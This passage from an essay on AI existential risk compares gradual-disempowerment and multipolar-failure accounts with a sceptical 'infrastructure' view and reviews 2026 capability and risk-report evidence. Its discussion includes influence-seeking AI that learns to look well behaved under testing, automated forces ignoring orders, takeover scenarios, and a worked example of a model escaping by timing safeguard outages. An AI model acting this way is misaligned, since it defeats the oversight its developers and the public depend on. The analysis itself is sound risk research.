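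Institutions also affect how safe AI is. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. This case fits the avalanche comparison less well than the submarines do, because a single engineer could have saved the woman's life by insisting that the brake stay on, though the pressure to take some other risk would have remained.

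Governments face similar pressure, with no regulator above them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. If two rival governments reason this way and suspect each other, both may end up with weapons that neither wanted.

### Getting what is measured

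Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained how risks can grow without anyone intending harm, but they did not argue that these risks lead to extinction. A month later, in *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described two ways humanity could lose control of its future. In both, he assumed that nobody works out how to make AI systems reliably try to do what people want.

His first story is about measurement. It is much easier to train a system to pursue something measurable, such as fewer reported crimes, than to pursue what people want, which is less crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. More patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and bring reports down to 540. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but enough victims would give up on filling it out that reports would fall to 420. A program that ranks policies by how few burglaries are reported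 would rank the longer form first. An official would probably notice the problem with that policy, but a program that tries millions of policies may also find some that lower the count for reasons no official can understand.

Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper". He expects people to notice such failures for a while and correct them with better measures and new restrictions. As the systems become more complicated, people will need AI to design the corrections, and they will have to train that AI on something measurable too. He expects companies to report profits that come increasingly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors will try to spend their gains on changing the world, but their advisers will manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. People really will get richer for a time, so experts will disagree about whether anything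 is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is.

This resembles Jordan's complaint that people keep using numbers that have lost their meaning. But in Jordan's ultrasound example, a better record of where the number came from would have exposed the mistake, whereas in Christiano's story the systems keep getting better at producing reassuring records.

Christiano's second story is closer to the agentic case. Training tries out a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because it can gain influence by doing work that people come to rely on. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. He finds it reassuring that training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to scheme. If influence-seekers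 arise, testing for good behaviour may only train them to appear well behaved.

The AI systems would remain useful until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might disrupt a few automated systems, their failure would disrupt others, and frightened people would make things worse. Christiano thinks this would leave behind a set of powerful AI systems that people probably could not get rid of, though to a bystander it might look like the collapse of any complicated system. People could also lose control quietly, if generals gave an order and found that the automated forces ignored it.

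In the comments, Richard Ngo asked why influence-seekers would let this happen, since those with the most influence would also have the most to lose. He wrote that the world might also not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make such an event likely. Wei Dai replied that something similar had happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. This example shows that a collective breakdown can happen without a conspiracy, but it does not show that one is likely among AI systems.

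### Competition with nobody in charge

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) shifted attention from the systems to the competition between them. He calls a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic* if it tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people take the lead along the way, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

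His main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that companies let it replace the managers, and companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and because human-run banks are too slow, they switch to digital currencies that leave auditors little to trace. They sell people goods at very low prices, so nobody can show in court that they harm consumers. By the time people realise that the companies are not working for humanity's long-term good, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

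Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, while countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. Every version ends the same way because companies gain by producing faster and people slow them down.

A hypothetical example shows why persuading one company to use human managers would do so little. Suppose fully automated companies account for 1% of an economy and grow 20% a year, while companies with human managers account for the rest and grow 3%. After about 30 years, the automated companies produce half of the economy's output, even if no human-managed company ever automates. Persuading half of the automated companies to bring back human managers at the start would delay that point by only about four and a half years. A tax or law that removed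 the difference in growth would prevent this shift.

Critch therefore treats the problem as one of *mechanism design*, which means designing rules that lead to a good result even when each party pursues its own interests. Jordan's motorway toll is an example. Critch also wants AI systems to have strong preferences against harming people, and he thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and arguably necessary.

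Critch also describes a *flash war*. Two hostile countries each build a system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, falsely reports an attack, and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but the war still happens because they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. More reliable detectors would make this war less likely, but so would ending a policy of deterring threats with threats.

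### Collapse by accumulation

In these stories, one process causes most of the damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) asks whether many smaller harms could have the same effect by interacting and making one another worse. She contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, superintelligence poses an existential risk because it could cause abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, existential risk results from smaller disruptions that build up and gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

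Kasirzadeh takes the philosopher Toby Ord as a representative of the decisive view because he reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, not several events that do great harm only in combination. For Ord, an existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, when humanity failed. Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out catastrophes that resemble climate change, in which each emission does almost nothing but the sum may do irreversible damage.

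She borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A *perturbation* disturbs one part, the disturbance *spreads through a network*, its effects *compound*, and at some *threshold* the whole system changes abruptly. A small power grid can illustrate all four. Suppose five lines can each carry 100 units of electricity and each carries 80. A storm brings down one line, which is the perturbation. Its load spreads to the other four, which then carry 100 each, the most they can hold.

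Now suppose demand has risen slowly over the years, so that each line carries 81 units when the same storm arrives. The four remaining lines would have to carry 101.25 each. One of them trips, leaving 135 units for each of the other three, which then fail too, and the whole grid goes down. The threshold was between 80 and 81 units per line, but households didn't notice when demand crossed it because they still had power until the storm.

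This example also suggests that Ord and Kasirzadeh are closer than their definitions imply, because the grid also has a decisive moment, when the storm hits. They differ more over prevention. Stopping one event makes people safe if that event is the whole danger, but a city with an overloaded grid is still at risk from the next storm even if it escapes this one. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends centralised control of advanced AI against decisive risks and, against accumulative ones, a network of monitoring bodies that share data, which would give society the kind of oversight the ultrasound clinic lacked.

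The measured feedback loops and cascades described earlier make her first three stages credible on a small scale. She illustrates the global version with a thought experiment set in 2040, *the perfect storm MISTER*, named after five social risks: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

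Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the five problems would have ended civilisation by itself.

The scenario is less gradual than the hypothesis it illustrates. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the scenario includes an orchestrated attack on three continents, which would require an attacker and would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario also stops at the potential for irreversible collapse, without showing why survivors could not rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected,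 as the spread of Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can become global within weeks, but economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also distinguish decisive from accumulative risks, but they say that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is extremely unlikely.

### When institutions stop needing people

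*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen while factories keep running and the economy grows.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. People can vote, complain and choose what to buy, and institutions also need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A culture needs people to create, share and enjoy it. This need gives people influence even when nobody in power cares about them. A dictator who wants to fire on a crowd, for example, has to find soldiers willing to do it.

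AI could remove that need one job at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper software can undercut its rivals, so they have to do the same. This can happen without any manager wanting people to lose influence.

The pressure to serve people then falls. Suppose a government spends 10 billion a year on schools, and educated workers pay 15 billion more in tax than they otherwise would. Even a government that cares only about money will run the schools. If AI takes over nine tenths of the work these workers did, the extra tax drops to 1.5 billion and the schools lose 8.5 billion a year. A government that cares about children will still pay for them, but one that cares only about money no longer has a reason to. The conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will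 likewise have little incentive to protect political rights.

People who lose influence in one part of society can normally use another to get it back. Workers whom employers treat badly can elect a government that protects them, and voters whom the government ignores can organise through newspapers, churches and clubs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these remedies at the same time. Rich automated companies would lobby the state and pay for much of the culture, and the state would depend on them for revenue. Citizens would find it harder to organise because AI would give the state unprecedented influence over what they think and do, and those who are used to AI companions and AI entertainment might not even want to. Each institution would then serve human interests less, because people could no longer use the others to correct it.

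In the last step, people have too little money, force or influence left to reverse the change. AI-run institutions could put the land, energy and food that people need to other uses, so people could go extinct. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent this and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

Evidence for this chain is thin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at how people use AI models today for cases of *situational disempowerment*, in which using AI leads someone to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Taking an AI's advice does not count by itself. The study links these cases to the larger scenario by arguing that if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values but still outcompete people working alone, important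 work will increasingly depart from those values. Nobody has yet shown that such teams win because of this departure.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) tells a similar story in which the winners are human. He thinks the pressing problem is "Humans vs Humans" rather than AI against humans. In his scenario, a few companies come to control much of the world's cognitive labour, and rich people no longer depend on the rest as workers, soldiers or inventors. The rich lose their reasons to support public education or a basic income, and may eventually see no reason for most people to exist. Meanwhile, people who cannot compete with AI stop investing in skills, which makes them even easier to replace. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme and compares it to what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

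### What each account requires

These accounts share a reluctance to blame a single machine, but they make quite different assumptions.

| Account | Superintelligence? | Misaligned goals? | Inference failure? | Trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear instability (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | No | No | No, though misjudging a rival adds to the danger | Yes, a crisis |
| Measurable proxies (Christiano) | No single one, but AI that outthinks people | Yes | Partly, if people trust the measures | No |
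| Influence-seekers (Christiano) | No single one, but AI that outwits its overseers | Yes | No | Usually |
| Production Web (Critch) | No single one, but AI that can run an economy | Yes, as he tells it | No | No |
| Flash war (Critch) | No | No | Yes | Yes, a false alarm |
| Accumulative collapse (Kasirzadeh) | No | No | Not strictly, but it adds to the damage | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | No single one, but AI that can replace most workers | Not necessarily | No | No |

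The accumulative hypothesis and the flash war are the best support for the infrastructure view, because neither requires AI systems to have goals of their own. In a flash war, as in the ultrasound story, people act on a reading that nobody checks, but the decision involves missiles. If either is a realistic route to extinction, a defender of the infrastructure view can cite it to explain how bad statistics could end the world.

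But most of the accounts in the table do not support the claim that bad inference is the problem. The automated companies in the Production Web might forecast demand perfectly, and the government that closes its schools has calculated correctly. Error bars and provenance records would change little in either case. Jordan's economic proposals fit these accounts much better than his statistical ones, because a toll or a contract changes what people gain from their choices.

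Four of the accounts require AI that can outthink, outwit or replace people, and these support the existential-risk case. A large group of systems that together do nearly everything better than humans is close to a superintelligence, even if no single system is one. Anyone who agrees with Jordan that imitating human intelligence is a distraction would find these accounts hard to adopt, because they depend on the imitation succeeding.

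### Would people fail to react?

The slow accounts seem to require people to watch their own decline for decades without stopping it. A sceptical reader objected to this in a comment on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, conceding that people are usually short-sighted but pointing out that they sometimes consider the consequences and act. The reader also doubted that society could keep roughly its present structure for so long without a major upheaval. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves cite a case that gives the objection some support, the Montreal Protocol, under which rival governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

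AI might also help people to react. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, argued that a world halfway to disaster would be unstable. He reasoned that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, but that if they had already lost the ability to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will come to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it. For example, a benefits office might employ reviewers who spend twenty minutes checking each of its software's decisions and change one in 200. A manager with a tight budget will let the software decide alone. If the software later starts making worse decisions, the people who would have noticed will no longer work there. The paper rejects the usual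 account, in which governments neglect slow problems because more conspicuous ones take up their attention, and better procedures could correct this. Its argument is theoretical and concerns a world around 2049, but removing human deliberation in this way requires neither malice nor new technology.

Christiano expects some governments to try to slow down, and expects those that do to fall behind economically and militarily. Countries would therefore need to coordinate, as they did in the ozone treaty, but this would probably be harder. Factories could replace the banned chemicals at a moderate cost, whereas a country that gave up AI on its own might lose much of its growth and its defence.

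Carvalho adds complacency as a psychological reason for inaction. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major impact on their own job. This complacency may not last, since many Americans had already turned against AI by September 2026, partly because of concerns about jobs.

The accounts also differ in how long people would have to stay passive. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Shulman questioned the timing, and Christiano accepted that the period between people losing control and machines taking over might last only about a year. A year of inaction is easy to believe, since Robodebt ran for four years after government lawyers had advised against it. But the shorter this period is, the more the account resembles the sudden takeover it was meant to replace.

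*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a serious weakness for gradual disempowerment, which needs progress to continue until machines can do most of the work. Before then, unemployed voters might block data centres, or a war might cut off the supply of chips. The accumulative hypothesis depends less on this assumption, because the technology in MISTER has to keep spreading only until the grids fail, and a society could in principle become fragile with AI no better than today's.

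### Misaligned agents in the last act

Critics also object that the gradual accounts start without a misaligned agent but bring one in at the end without saying so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that competition could make misaligned AI much harder to handle, and that a few people might gain extreme power. But it finds the risk "much less convincing" if AI systems do what their controllers want and everybody is still supposed to lose power. It argues that a small ruling group would have strong reasons to keep control, and that Kulveit and colleagues never explain concretely how such a group would lose it. It guesses that everybody losing power in this way is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise expected either powerful humans or plainly misaligned AI to end up in charge.

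The complaint clearly applies to Christiano. Shulman objected in 2019 that the essay's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control, and Christiano agreed that a robot takeover follows soon after his first story. He had emphasised the period before the takeover because he thinks people could still prevent the disaster then. Critch's automated companies also pursue objectives that he describes as misaligned with human survival. It is hard to see why their software would destroy the air that shareholders breathe if it did what shareholders wanted.

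AI systems can leave all their owners worse off even when each system is aligned with its own owners. Suppose a thousand companies each have an AI that faithfully serves its owners. Each company can build a factory that earns its owners $10 million but does $50 million of damage to the air, spread equally over the owners of all the companies. The owners' share of the damage from their own factory is only $50,000, so their AI recommends building it. If every company follows this advice, each group of owners gains $10 million and suffers $50 million of damage.

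However, a loyal and very capable AI would also warn its owners that they are heading for a $40 million loss and offer to negotiate a limit with the other 999. For the disaster to end in extinction, those negotiations would have to keep failing even when the owners' lives were at stake. This can happen, especially between hostile governments, but it needs more explanation than Critch's stories provide.

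Critch thinks he can blame both competition and the machines, just as a doctor can describe the body both chemically and biologically. That is a fair reply to anyone who asks for a single cause, and it makes his account compatible with the agentic case. It also means that his stories, as he tells them, don't show that catastrophe can happen without misaligned goals. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes misaligned superintelligence as a danger that could kill people earlier and faster, and gradual disempowerment as a further problem for worlds that survive.

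The critics' own alternative is that a small group with obedient AI might rule permanently, needing nobody else's labour or consent. If everyone else lost their prospects for good, this could be an existential catastrophe, even if every machine obeyed its owners and every forecast was accurate. Neither camp's main danger covers this case. It is closest to the concentration of power that Siddarth and colleagues warned about in 2021, and better statistics would not prevent it.

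## Which premises the infrastructure view denies

The agentic case and most of the gradual accounts depend on AI that can outthink or replace people. A defender of the infrastructure view could reject them all by denying that such AI is coming, and Jordan sometimes does. He and his allies also argue that intelligence is collective, that failing systems deserve priority, and that safety is a property of whole systems. These claims do not depend on how capable AI becomes. Only the denial that superintelligence is coming would defeat the existential-risk case outright, and events since 2018 have weakened that claim more than the others.

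### No superintelligence in prospect

The fourth premise of the agentic case, that a sufficiently capable system could overcome human opposition, could be true even if nobody ever builds such a system. But the danger the agentic case describes exists only if someone does. So if superintelligence is not in prospect, the infrastructure view rebuts the agentic case even if this premise is true.

A system could have all three properties that worry Carlsmith and still fail at the physical tasks LeCun points to. To answer Carlsmith, Jordan would therefore have to show that people will build neither superintelligence nor these more limited systems.

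The claim also needs a date. If superintelligence were impossible before 2060, the warnings about this decade would be wrong, but the premises could all still hold for the 2060s. Jordan calls superintelligence science fiction without giving a date or a reason, and that label doesn't rule it out, since moon landings were also science fiction until 1969.

### One mind or many

Jordan argues in his 2025 paper that much of human intelligence has social and cultural origins. If so, it is a mistake to imagine a superintelligence as one brilliant mind that works everything out alone.

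None of the five premises requires a single mind. MIRI's illustration is a nation of fast-thinking scientists, and Christiano's influence-seekers are many separate systems. A group of machines can also have goals that nobody intended. Jordan allows that an AI model may serve goals of its own, but the incentives he proposes take those goals as given, whereas the second premise is about why the goals would be wrong.

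The claim does have some force against the fourth premise. In Jordan's airport example, a planner has to know how much of a hurry each driver is in to allocate the motorway well, but not to block it. Seizing control can take much less local knowledge than serving people well, but keeping things running afterwards takes a great deal. To run its data centres without people, a system would need to replace chip makers, miners and power station crews, and everything they know about their machines. This could delay a takeover or give the system a reason to keep people around. A takeover would still be possible, because the system could buy much of what it needs in the same markets as everyone else and learn the rest over time.

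### Hinton's copies

In his October interview with Cerf, Jordan disputed one argument for how superintelligence could arise. By Jordan's account, Geoffrey Hinton believes that researchers have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. Hinton then expects that they could make unlimited copies and combine what the copies learn, leading to exponential growth and eventually superintelligence. Jordan said that none of these steps is credible. He also said that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. He was kinder to Yoshua Bengio, another prominent researcher who warns of extinction, because Bengio works directly on safety.

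Hinton's own version, which he set out in talks and interviews after leaving Google in 2023, starts from a difference between brains and computers. A person's knowledge lies in the strengths of connections between brain cells. Those strengths are useful only in that one brain, so the knowledge dies with the person, except for what they passed on through words or example. A digital model stores its knowledge as numbers, called weights, that work equally well in any copy. Hinton told the BBC that the copies were like 10,000 people who all automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

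Hinton also said that for decades he had assumed that making models more like brains would improve them. By 2023 he suspected that the models already had a better way of learning than the brain, because they knew far more facts than any person while having roughly a hundredth as many connections. His argument does not depend on understanding how the brain works, though Jordan is right that nobody does.

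Developers also routinely copy models and combine what the copies learn. Suppose two copies of a model train on different texts. Based on the first copy's errors, a certain weight should rise by 0.4, and based on the second copy's errors, it should fall by 0.2. The training program averages the two changes and raises the weight by 0.1 in both copies. The copies remain identical, and each has now learned from both texts. Developers do this with thousands of processors and billions of weights.

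The last step is the weak one. Sharing knowledge quickly does not guarantee exponential growth, since 10,000 copies that read similar books will mostly learn the same things. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between copies, which is why the nine AI judges' opinions were worth about two independent votes. Jordan's ultrasound story suggests a better objection than any he gave Cerf. If one copy learned from a British study that white spots mean a risk of 1 in 20, perfect sharing would spread that figure faster than any medical journal. It would immediately reach the copies that read scans from sharper machines, where the figure is wrong.

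This objection shows that copies can all make the same mistake, but not that they will be less capable than people. Hinton supports the first steps with facts about how computers learn and the last with his own judgement. Jordan gave Cerf a conclusion without an argument. Even a complete refutation of Hinton would rule out only one route to superintelligence, because neither Carlsmith nor MIRI relies on copying a brain. Hinton's copies also weaken the reply to the agentic case that intelligence is collective, since 10,000 machines that pool what they learn are a collective.

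### Priorities and whole systems

The claim that failing systems deserve priority does not contradict any of the five premises. A government could accept them all and still fix its benefits software first. The claim would be relevant to the premises only if its defenders meant that failing systems are more likely than misaligned AI to cause an unrecoverable catastrophe. They would then need to argue that misaligned AI is unlikely to cause one, which again depends on how capable AI will become.

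The claim that safety is a property of whole systems is more useful, because a misaligned model does little harm if the system around it prevents it from acting. A chemical plant can safely contain a dangerous substance. If engineers could also safely contain any AI model, the fourth premise would be false.

However, the usual engineering calculations assume that faults occur at random. Suppose a company runs a model at 1,000 sites, each with three independent safeguards, and each safeguard is down for one hour in every hundred. If the model makes one dangerous mistake a year at each site, one mistake in a million will happen while all three safeguards are down, so the company can expect an accident about once in a thousand years. Now suppose the model has the goal of escaping and can detect when the safeguards are down. At each site, all three are down for one hour in a million, so across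 1,000 sites it gets an opportunity about every six weeks.

Safeguards do fail unnoticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts text to catch dangerous content. Jordan could fairly take this as support, since the weakness was in the system around the models. Engineers can also design for an opponent, as banks do for thieves, by hiding which alarms are working. But this means accepting that the model might be an opponent. Treating safety as a property of whole systems therefore does not refute the case for existential risk, but it does suggest where to work on that risk.

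### The 2018 list and the 2026 record

Only the claim about capability remains as a possible answer, and readers can check Jordan's judgement against his 2018 essay. He wrote that "high-level reasoning and thought remain elusive" sixty years after researchers first set out to build them into machines. He expected that computers would not match humans at reasoning abstractly about real-world situations for the foreseeable future. He also listed unsolved problems that were easy to forget amid the excitement over AI: bringing meaning and reasoning into language processing, inferring causes, representing uncertainty in a way computers can handle, and building systems that form and pursue long-term goals.

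The list was a fair description of 2018, but the expectation about reasoning has held up poorly. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

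Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In September, OpenAI had solved another of the most prestigious problems in mathematics, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, and in October it had released 706 significant results at once. So AI can now do high-level reasoning, at least in mathematics.

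Three other measures cover longer and less abstract work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, which come mostly from software tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, covers work that the company's researchers handed to AI agents. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic published the latest score on this index when it released Claude Fable 5.2.

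| Measure | Earlier | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, best public models | about 1 hour (March 2025) | up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks (November) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October) |
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November) |

*Meaning and reasoning in language* is the item on Jordan's list that AI has most clearly overtaken. A freelance project begins with a client's description in ordinary words, and an agent that misunderstands it will not produce professional work. There are still gaps. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a METR test.

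*Long-term goals* involve two abilities, pursuing a goal over a long period and choosing the goal. AI systems now pursue goals for much longer than they could in 2018, but people still mostly choose them. Alpöge picked his problem, and in an earlier post from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This limits AI's value as an independent scientist more than it limits the danger, because none of the five premises requires a system to invent its own goal.

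None of these measures tests *causality* directly. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. A good monitor has to work out why something went wrong, but can also rely on many familiar patterns. METR's test of designing new evaluations is harder. A useful evaluation has to reveal what a model will do elsewhere, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed ones useful. METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

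*Uncertainty* remains the weakest item, or at least the one with the least evidence of progress. The 2026 measures count successes but don't record how confident a model was in each answer, so they cannot show whether models have become less overconfident. The Riemann proof did not need error bars because a checking program accepts or rejects every step, but a doctor reading an ultrasound has no such program. Jordan was therefore closest to right about uncertainty, the problem that matters most to the infrastructure view, and most wrong about the reasoning that the agentic case depends on most.

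### How far to trust the trend

METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. MIRI's example of a persistent agent spends six months moving a factory, which is about 1,000 working hours. Going from 27 hours to 1,000 takes a little over five doublings, so if the trend continued, models would reach that length in about 19 months, in mid-2028. They would still fail half the time, and the trend comes from software tasks, which don't involve physical delays such as late deliveries.

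Statisticians have questioned the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so this criticism applies more to earlier progress.

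In another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours. At the present pace, this would shift the factory date by only about four months, because errors in the horizon affect the date much less than errors in the doubling time.

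Ramez Naam (2026) makes a more damaging criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark estimates of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time were 33 times what OpenAI's data supported and 41 times what Google's supported. If performance on real work lagged by a factor of 33 but improved at the same pace, the delay would be about 18 months. But Naam finds that task length in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, AI that can complete six-month projects could be many years away.

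His benchmark figures are partly conversions from another index, and four months is a short time to measure a trend. Staff may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By 5 March, she already considered that guess much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure is only slightly above her original guess, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

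### When safety rests on limited capability

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating with several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

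METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, giving less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

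METR agrees with Jordan that present AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goals, and for a similar reason. This is the best support for the infrastructure view, but a safety argument that relies on limited capability weakens as models improve. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could overcome people if its safeguards failed, and a 50% chance that they would fail. The risk is then 1 in 2,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 1 in 40, even though the company has made no new mistakes.

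Jordan's concern about provenance applies to METR's verdict, which describes the models Anthropic had in July 2026. Using it to reassure people about a model from 2027 would repeat the geneticist's mistake.

The models are changing quickly, and AI now contributes to the change. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably caused most of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would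 stop further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Even so, anyone who defends the infrastructure view by pointing to AI's limited capability now has to explain why the limits will last.

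### From proofs to power

The best available explanation is that success on checkable tasks is different from power over institutions. Developers train models by letting them try a task many times and rewarding success. A proof checker can score each attempt immediately. A plan to gain control of a parliament might take years to succeed or fail, nobody can run it a million times, and the people it targets will change their behaviour once they notice. Training might therefore make a model superhuman at mathematics but only mediocre at conspiring to gain power.

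Some evidence fits this reply. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers. Williams raises the possibility of AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Institutions also control things that no calculation can produce, such as budget approval or an army's loyalty.

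The freelance results are evidence against such a sharp distinction. People judge those projects, often with no single correct answer to compare them with, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. AI can also struggle with checkable work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, although engineers can test such code.

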